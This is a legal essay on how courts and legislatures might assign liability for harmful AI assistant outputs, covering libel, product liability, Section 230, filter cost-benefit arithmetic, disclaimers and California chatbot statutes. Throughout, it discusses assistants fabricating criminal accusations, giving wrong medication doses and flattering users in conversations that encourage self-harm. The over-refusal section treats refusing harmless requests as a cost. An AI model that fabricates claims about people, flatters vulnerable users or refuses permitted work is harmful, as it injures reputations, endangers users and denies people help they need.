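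The legal scholar Nina Brown starts from product liability itself. Under her approach, the roofer's lawyer would ask how often the assistant makes false accusations and what a safer version would cost, and wouldn't need to find an employee who knew about the roofer. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about new legal scholarship, treats Brown's approach as a foundation for Volokh's.

This approach conflicts with the First Amendment if it imposes strict liability. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court required at least some fault before a state could hold a publisher liable for defaming a private person on a matter of public concern. The workable version therefore bases liability on negligent design, and in that form Brown's approach is close to Volokh's.

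### Can a developer suppress one falsehood?

Filters miss some false answers and block some harmless ones. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people a year ask an assistant about the roofer, and 20 of them would get an answer that falsely reports a conviction. A filter catches 95 percent of the false answers and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the other 980. One person still reads the accusation and about 20 lose a harmless answer, a result most roofers would gladly accept.

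Volokh expects a filter to be feasible because people who want to know about someone usually just type the name, and few will try to trick the software into repeating a libel. He thinks a company whose model does well on the bar exam should have to prove it can't check its output for one person's name beside an embezzlement conviction. His argument is persuasive for a service the developer runs itself, but a developer that has published its model's weights can't add a filter to copies on other people's computers.

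By September 2026, Keene was objecting to new descriptions, including "former drug-dealing kingpin." A filter that blocks the claim that he is serving a life sentence would not catch that phrase. A reviewer would also find it harder to judge, because court records can show whether a man is serving life, but no public record defines "kingpin."

### The cost, and the risk of silencing the truth

If a developer received 100,000 complaints a year and each took a reviewer an hour at $60, reviewing them would cost $6 million a year. The largest developers could easily afford that, but a small one might not. Volokh answers that newspapers have to investigate too. In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a finding of actual malice against a newspaper partly because nobody there had listened to tapes that might have disproved its story. But unlike a newspaper,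 which chooses whom to write about, an assistant will discuss anyone a user names.

Lawsuits would add to the cost. Volokh, in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, accepts that allowing any claims will bring many more, "sound or not." The tort scholar John Goldberg, who reviewed Volokh's work for Jotwell, is less gloomy about the prospect of liability but agrees that AI companies are more exposed than traditional platforms.

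The greater danger is that people will use notices to hide the truth. A contractor who did defraud his customers could write the same letter as the roofer. A developer loses almost nothing by blocking the statement but risks a lawsuit by refusing. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court refused to make online services liable after notice, partly because liability would give them an incentive to remove whatever anyone complained about. Section 230 protected AOL, but it probably won't protect a developer whose model invented the claim.

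Volokh limits the danger by distinguishing invented statements from disputed ones. He would not make the company investigate an allegation that its assistant accurately reports from a credible source, but he sees little reason to let the software keep producing an accusation or quotation that appears in no source. Under this distinction, the dishonest contractor could not make the company block the accusation if it appeared in a court record or newspaper report. The roofer in the repeated claim could not either, and would have to pursue the news page's publisher.

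Any notice rule should include that limit. A developer could also ask for the exact output and some evidence that it is false, and block only that assertion, not every mention of the person. The developer should tell users when it has withheld something. This precision matters more when the name is common, because another John Miller may have a real conviction.

### What a disclaimer should excuse

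If a general notice that AI makes mistakes were enough to defeat a libel suit, the whole category of lawsuits would be moot, the Technology & Marketing Law Blog observes. Google came close to arguing that such a notice is enough in a January 2026 brief in Keene's case, which said ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts, according to Mealey's *Google: Disclaimers Mean Users Wouldn't Believe AI Overviews Convey Facts* (2026). Durkin found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all, so he did not have to rule on the argument.

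The case for giving warnings weight is that they are true and useful, and companies would have a reason to stop giving them if plaintiffs could use them to prove malice, as Walters tried to. In *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh considers perhaps the strongest argument for immunity to be a related one, that an assistant offers a tentative first answer, which a user who understands this can find valuable before checking elsewhere.

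But many users don't check. When an AI Overview appears on a Google results page, clicks on ordinary results fall from about 15 percent to about 8 percent, according to Pew Research figures in Malwarebytes' *Google can be liable for false AI Overviews, court rules* (2026). This suggests that Google's users often stop their research at the overview. The figures don't show how many users were misled, since some may have received a correct answer.

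Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) cites tests in which AI Overviews contained mistakes about 10 percent of the time. A user told only that errors are possible can't tell which answers to distrust, and a system that is right about nine times in ten is believable enough that a false answer could lose a roofer a job. The essay also objects to companies that honor their chatbots' statements when it suits them and disown them when it doesn't.

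A disclaimer should therefore count for more when it is specific, and less when the company advertises its assistant as reliable. A developer can't reasonably promise customers reliable answers and then tell a judge that no sensible person would believe them. That position would be especially awkward if the developer also claimed First Amendment protection because of how much users learn from the assistant. OpenAI would still have beaten Walters under this approach, because ChatGPT told Riehl that it couldn't open the document he was asking about. A homeowner who reads a fluent account of a roofer's conviction, with only a line of small print underneath, doesn't get that kind of specific warning.

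## What duty to avoid harmful outputs follows from each category

A developer has to choose its precautions before any court decides which category its assistant belongs to, so it needs to know how much its duties depend on the category.

The table below applies each category to the four sample outputs. It includes a column for broadcast-style rules, meaning a right of reply and limits on what children can hear, although no such rules apply to assistants today. Each entry is a prediction about American law, assuming a court accepted the column's label.

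| Output | Editorial speech | Carriage | Broadcast-style rules | Product behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud accusation | Yes: arguably before release, clearly on notice. Reasonable checks, then blocking the claim | Never for a true carrier; on notice for a distributor. Blocking the claim | Yes, once the answer goes out. Telling the roofer and offering him a reply | Rarely, because product law mostly excludes harm to reputation |
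| Wrong dose | Probably never, unless the developer vouched for the answer | Never for a figure delivered intact; before release for one the system garbles. Accurate delivery | Never, because a dose is not a public controversy | Yes, before release. Testing, a reasonably safe design and adequate warnings |
| Long conversation | Doubtful. At least not deliberately encouraging self-harm; reasonable care before release if a court follows *Weirum* | Never, and cutting the user off might breach the duty to serve | For children only, before release. Keeping harmful material from them | Yes, before release. Detecting danger, offering help and limiting flattery |
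| Repeated claim | Yes under libel law, but Section 230 probably removes it | On notice at most, and Section 230 probably removes that too | Yes, once the answer goes out. Offering the roofer a reply | Rarely, for the same reason as the fraud accusation |

### Where the label changes the result

The category matters most in the wrong-dose example. If the answer is treated as a product, the developer must check for dangerous dosage errors before parents start using the assistant. If it is treated like a page in the mushroom guide, the developer has no duty to investigate it, and the family may recover no damages.

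For the fraud accusation, the editorial and product labels lead to nearly the same lawsuit. *Gertz* rules out strict liability on matters of public concern, so a design claim has to allege negligence. Under either label, the roofer's lawyer would present the developer's error rates, a safer design and any complaint letter the developer had ignored.

Section 230 affects the developer's duty over the repeated claim more than any of the labels do. An American developer probably owes the roofer nothing for an accurate summary, even after he complains. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a German developer would have to correct the summary once the roofer complained.

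For the long conversation, the label mainly changes when the duty begins. Under product law, the duty covers decisions the developer made before the user signed up, such as how much weight to give approval in training. Under editorial law, the family has much less recourse unless somebody at the company wanted the harm or a court extends *Weirum*.

The duties differ less once the developer knows about a particular danger. *Winter* excused a publisher from checking its books for errors, but that excuse is of little help to a developer that already knows about the error. If a pharmacist reports that the assistant keeps giving the same wrong dose, the sensible response is to verify the pharmacist's figure and fix the assistant, however a court classifies the answer.

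### What a filter is worth

A duty to take reasonable care still leaves open how much care is reasonable. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while the man who should have been watching it was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the barge's owner was careless if the burden of a precaution, B, was less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

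B < P × L

Here is the same comparison for conversations like the long one, with invented numbers. Users have 10 million risky conversations with an assistant each year, and 20 of these lead to serious harm that a court would value at $5 million each. The total harm is

20 × $5 million = $100 million

A filter that costs $10 million a year would prevent half of it, or $50 million. The filter would also wrongly block 100,000 conversations, one percent of the total. Before counting those, the net benefit is

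$50 million − $10 million = $40 million

and the break-even cost of a wrongful block is

$40 million ÷ 100,000 = $400

The filter is worth having unless each wrongful block costs more than $400 on average. Most would cost far less. For example, a novelist whose scene about suicide triggers the filter loses a few minutes. But some blocked users may be in distress and have nobody else to talk to. If wrongful blocks led to eight serious harms a year, those harms would cost $40 million and cancel the filter's benefit.

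Suppose the developer could also make the filter stricter at no extra running cost, preventing 15 harms instead of 10 but wrongly blocking 600,000 conversations instead of 100,000. Preventing the 5 additional harms is worth $25 million, so the stricter setting is worthwhile only if each of the 500,000 additional wrongful blocks does less than $50 of harm. A jury could reasonably find a developer careless for having no filter and still accept its decision not to use the stricter setting.

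A family can lose even if the company was careless, because the plaintiff usually has to prove that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the injury. If a filter prevents exactly half of all harms, each family can show only a 50 percent chance that it would have prevented theirs, which falls just short. If the developer kept the conversation, an expert could get better evidence by running the missing filter on it to see at which message, if any, it would have been triggered.

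### Making the company pay for the rest

Ten serious harms a year still occur with the filter. Under negligence, the families bear those losses because the company took reasonable care. Under full strict liability, the company pays for them too. The table assumes that courts award full damages and correctly identify the harms the filter would have prevented, and it leaves out the cost of wrongful blocks.

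| Rule | Company's cost without the filter | Company's cost with the filter | Loss that families bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $50 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| Strict liability | $100 million | $60 million | None |

The filter saves the company $40 million under either rule, so the incentive to install it is the same. Under strict liability, though, the company still owes $50 million a year afterward, so it has a reason to pay for research into better filters or to stop serving the users most at risk. Under negligence it has little reason to do either unless a court would call the omission careless. The remaining $50 million comes to only $5 for each risky conversation, which the company could spread over its customers.

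American product law often stops short of this. An assistant with a reasonable filter may pass the risk-utility test, in which case the manufacturer owes nothing for the remaining harms. The law on abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting comes closer, because care is no defense. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model state bill that would put the development, training and release of frontier models in that class. In its summary, the institute argues that strict liability would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. The bill's strict liability covers catastrophic harm, so the family in the long conversation would probably still have to rely on ordinary tort law, which the bill leaves in place.

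Strict liability has a weakness that matters particularly for assistants. It makes the company compensate the people its answers injure, but not the users it wrongly refuses. Suppose each wrongful block costs the user $1,000 in lost help and costs the company $5 in lost business. The filter then prevents $50 million in harm at a total cost of $110 million, a net loss for the public. The company installs it anyway, because it spends $10.5 million to save $50 million in damages. An ideal negligence rule would avoid this result, because a court would count the users' losses when deciding whether the company was careless to leave the filter out. In practice, though, a jury may overlook those losses because it sees the injured family but not the users who were refused.

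### Refusing too much

Engineers call refusing a harmless request *over-refusal*. A nurse may need to know what dose of a drug is fatal, and a worried friend may want to know how to talk to someone who is suicidal. Refusing both requests lowers the risk to the assistant's developer but makes the assistant less useful to people trying to prevent a death.

The categories treat these users differently. Editorial speech gives the developer its strongest right to refuse and gives the nurse no claim. Carriage is the only category under which the nurse could sue over the refusal itself, although even a carrier can impose reasonable conditions. Broadcasting is a cautionary example, because the FCC eventually found that its duty of balance had led stations to avoid controversial subjects. In product law, a court considers lost usefulness when it weighs the design as a whole, but a customer ordinarily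 can't collect damages for a safe product's refusal to help.

A developer that is liable only for what its assistant says will tend to make it say less. Courts can partly correct this by treating an assistant's refusals as evidence of the burden a proposed precaution would impose. A plaintiff's expert who recommends a filter should have to report how many harmless requests it blocks, and on which subjects. The developer may have better figures, so judges should make it disclose them.

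Refusal is also a crude precaution. In the wrong-dose example, checking the dose against an approved table would serve the parent better than refusing to answer. In the long conversation, ending the chat could leave the user alone when he most needs support, while continuing it and offering a way to reach a counselor might help him. A duty to avoid harmful outputs should favor these responses over refusing to answer or ending the chat.

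### Do precautions help or hurt in court?

Developers sometimes fear that doing more to prevent harm will lead courts to hold them responsible for more of it. The *Prodigy* ruling justified that fear, but Congress responded with Section 230, which also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. That protection is a better fit for an assistant that declines to show a web page than for one that writes a bad answer itself.

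A company's own checks can still be used as evidence against it. Judge Seeborg thought a jury could infer that Meta knew about the scam advertisements because they had passed its review. An internal test can count against a company just as much if it identified a safer prompt that the company then did not use.

Precautions can also create duties. A person who undertakes to protect somebody can be liable for doing it carelessly, particularly if the other person relied on that protection. If a developer tells parents it will alert them when their child is in danger, they may watch the child less closely. If the alert then fails because nobody tested it, the developer may be more exposed to liability than if it had promised nothing.

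On the other hand, OpenAI beat Walters partly because an expert testified about its efforts to reduce errors and Walters had no evidence to rebut the testimony. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that thorough documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers, using case studies from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. The nuclear comparison is imperfect because Congress caps the liability of American nuclear operators, and no similar cap protects AI companies. But a company without records has trouble proving that it was careful, especially if its model and system prompt have changed several times since the injury.

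On balance, precautions strengthen a company's legal position if it acts on what it learns. A test that reveals a danger hurts the company if it ignores the result. Not testing can hurt it too, because a lawyer can ask why it never looked for an obvious problem. A lawyer might ask OpenAI this about flattery, for example.

Congress could make the incentive clearer. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes it as the first stand-alone bill to offer developers a conditional shield from liability in exchange for transparency about a model's training and specifications. This exchange would remove the fear that disclosure only helps plaintiffs. But a developer can accurately describe an unsafe model, so a sound version would also require developers to fix the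 serious problems they disclose.

### The duty to describe the product truthfully

Some duties apply however a court classifies the output. A developer that advertises its assistant as safe is making its own statement, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising.

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia relied on this principle when they sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. The states filed separately in their own courts, but they share lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical (Bernard and Hendrix). Florida had already sued in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims. In *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Levy (2026) connects the suits to Meta's August settlement over children's safety.

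The states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims and also dispute its claims that ChatGPT is trustworthy and reliable. They list outputs that allegedly encouraged violence, suicide or delusions, or gave dangerous medical advice, along with less dramatic ones such as poor tax advice. According to the complaints, OpenAI created a false impression of safety in part through its nonprofit status, an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research, and the age ratings it claimed for its app.

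*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. In August, OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. Leading the industry would not fully answer the charge, because a company can do so and still claim more than it can prove.

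The theory lets a state use a harmful output, such as a wrong dose, as evidence that a claim of reliability was false, without asking a court to punish the output as speech. The state doesn't have to show that the answer was a product or that the developer was its author, but it does have to identify a claim specific enough to be false. "We care about safety" is probably too vague, while "we test every model on children's medicine doses" could be proven false.

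A developer can satisfy this duty by testing before it makes a claim, stating the limits of the test and withdrawing the claim when a new model makes it untrue. It can also comply by making no claims, so deception law doesn't guarantee a safe assistant. The penalties usually go to the state instead of the injured family.

Parts of the complaints go beyond deception. The states cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion as signs that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged, and some allege that it collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The data and testing claims concern the company's conduct and raise few questions about speech. The manipulation claim will revive the dispute over design and content if the states seek an order changing how ChatGPT talks.

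### California's rules for companion chatbots

A legislature can also impose specific duties without classifying output as speech or a product. California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and requires their operators to have protocols for suicide and self-harm. For users an operator knows to be minors, SB 243 also requires reminders every three hours to take a break and reasonable measures against sexually explicit content, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026).

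The statute defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Eichen and Leong, of the law firm ZwillGen, think this probably includes some general-purpose assistants. The assistant in the long conversation would be a good candidate. The hardware chain's assistant would probably fall under an exemption for customer service bots, even if it ran on the same model.

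On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which replaces the provisions on minors with much more detailed ones. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes it as part of a set of child-safety bills. An operator will have to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Most of the new duties begin on July 1, 2027. Operators that admit children must then, among other things:

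- assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot
- publish a policy explaining how they prevent those harms
- turn off lasting memory of conversations by default
- respond to a credible and imminent threat of self-harm by notifying a linked parent or giving the child a direct way to reach a crisis line

These duties begin before release, as they would in product law, but a company can know in advance what will satisfy them. One jury deciding whether an assistant was defective might require a parental alert, while another might find the alert intrusive. Adam's Law lets the operator choose between the alert and the crisis line.

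The duties still have to satisfy the First Amendment. A default that turns off memory should be fairly easy to defend, but a crisis protocol is harder to defend because it depends on what the user is discussing and requires the operator to provide particular information. California could answer that a working telephone number is a fact and that the state has a compelling interest in preventing a child's suicide. That interest probably makes the protocol the easiest of the content-based rules to uphold.

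The closest reported challenge concerns a different California law, AB 56, which will require mental health warnings on social media. NetChoice argues that the state may not force services to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. *No 1st Amend exception for CA* (Bilyk, 2026) also reports the accusation that California is using worries about public mental health as a back door.

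The Supreme Court has allowed states to require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts. But in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it sided with anti-abortion pregnancy centers that challenged a California law requiring them to post notices about state-funded abortions. By that standard, a notice that the user is talking to an AI is legally much safer than a warning about a disputed effect on mental health. A victory for NetChoice would therefore not necessarily defeat SB 243, but it would encourage developers to challenge any required message that goes beyond plain fact.

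### "The AI did it"

Under California's AB 316, also in force since January 1, 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend itself against a lawsuit by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Without this rule, a developer that can't call an output somebody else's words might try blaming the model instead.

AB 316 doesn't create a new duty. The parent of the sick child must still prove negligence or a defect, and the company can still dispute what caused the illness, whether anyone could have foreseen it and whether others share the blame. In California, the company can no longer defend itself by arguing that the model acted by itself, but it can still make the similar-sounding argument that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do. That argument would be weak if the model gave a wrong dose, because OpenAI has listed such errors as a known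 risk.

The statute also can't take away a constitutional defense. A developer that can no longer blame the model may still argue that the output is protected speech, although it would then be claiming the answer as its own editorial work. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would go further than AB 316 and also rule out the defense that the AI model behaved unexpectedly or contrary to its design.

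Because AB 316 covers companies that modify or use AI as well as those that develop it, the hardware chain couldn't blame the model's autonomy either, though it could still blame the model's maker. Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat the maker as the manufacturer unless a third party had substantially altered the AI model, and would let courts hold several of the companies involved liable for the whole loss.

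Congress is considering a related rule, the SAFE AI Act, which would set federal safety requirements for frontier models. Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) released an outline of it on November 19, 2026. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections, so laws such as AB 316 could remain (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft text followed on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

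*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. AB 316, by contrast, only removes a defense. Under the draft, the lack of intent that makes an output hard to classify as speech would help make the developer liable. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the commerce secretary would get power to issue emergency orders almost immediately.

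The scope of such a rule would depend largely on the words "action" and "third party." An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer has plainly acted against a third party, and an agent that posts a false review of the roofer probably has too. It is less clear that an assistant acts against the roofer when it only answers a homeowner's question, and a court might read the rule narrowly to avoid conflict with the First Amendment. The user in the long conversation is not a third party, so his family would probably need to rely on ordinary negligence or product law. That is a serious gap if Congress wants the bill to cover companion chatbots.

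### Sorting by function and harm

Many of these difficulties come from giving one label to everything an assistant does. A court could instead ask what each output did for the user and what kind of harm followed. Under this hybrid view, the court would treat an accurate quotation like a distributor's copy, a false statement about a person as a possible libel, and a dangerous technical answer like a faulty chart. Political argument would receive the full protection of editorial speech, and ordinary negligence law would cover harmful actions by an agent.

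Parts of this approach already exist. Judge Gonzalez Rogers considered social media features one at a time, and Volokh separates hosting other people's posts from recommending them. A bill can sort outputs in a similar way. In the July 2026 text of *The Frontier Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), which Trahan has since revised, the risks covered included certain conduct without meaningful human oversight, including cyberattacks and acts that would be theft or assault if a person committed them. The text excluded information in a model's output if a source other than a foundation model already made it publicly accessible in much the same form, so the rule could apply to a model's conduct but not to public information it repeated.

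The hybrid view leads to sensible results for the sample outputs. The roofer would sue for libel and have to prove fault, while the parent would sue under product liability law and might not need to prove it. A developer could defend a pessimistic essay as speech without gaining immunity for an assistant that fails to notice a user in danger.

Applying a different rule to each part of an answer makes the law harder to predict. One answer may quote a health website, change the dose and assure a parent that there is no need to call a doctor. The quotation, the altered dose and the reassurance could each fall under a different rule, and a jury might have to separate the effects of three statements that the parent read together. The developer would have trained a single model to produce all three, long before it knew what anyone would ask. A large company can hire lawyers to work through the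 possibilities, but a small one may block medical questions instead.

Subjects also overlap. A woman might ask a medical question about the dose of an abortion drug, and American states bitterly disagree about such drugs. If product rules applied to every medical answer, a state that opposes the drug could try to use them against a correct answer. The product rule should therefore apply only when an answer contains a factual error that a pharmacist could identify and that error leads to physical injury, whether or not the state approves of the drug.

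Companies can also lobby over every boundary. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. Definitions based on function encourage this, because a company can describe the same assistant as a companion, a search tool or a customer service bot.

The alternative isn't very predictable either, because after *Garcia* and *Walters* a developer can't assume that courts will treat all its output as a product or all of it as speech. The hybrid view would be easier to use if courts started with the harm and considered function only when the harm didn't settle which law applied. Developers can often foresee the harm better than the function, and they already test for many kinds of harm, including bad medical advice and encouragement of self-harm. Legislatures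 could then add specific duties where they know what they want, as California did with the crisis line. The altered dose would be a product case because a child was poisoned, and the court wouldn't have to decide whether the assistant had been acting as a search engine or a nurse.
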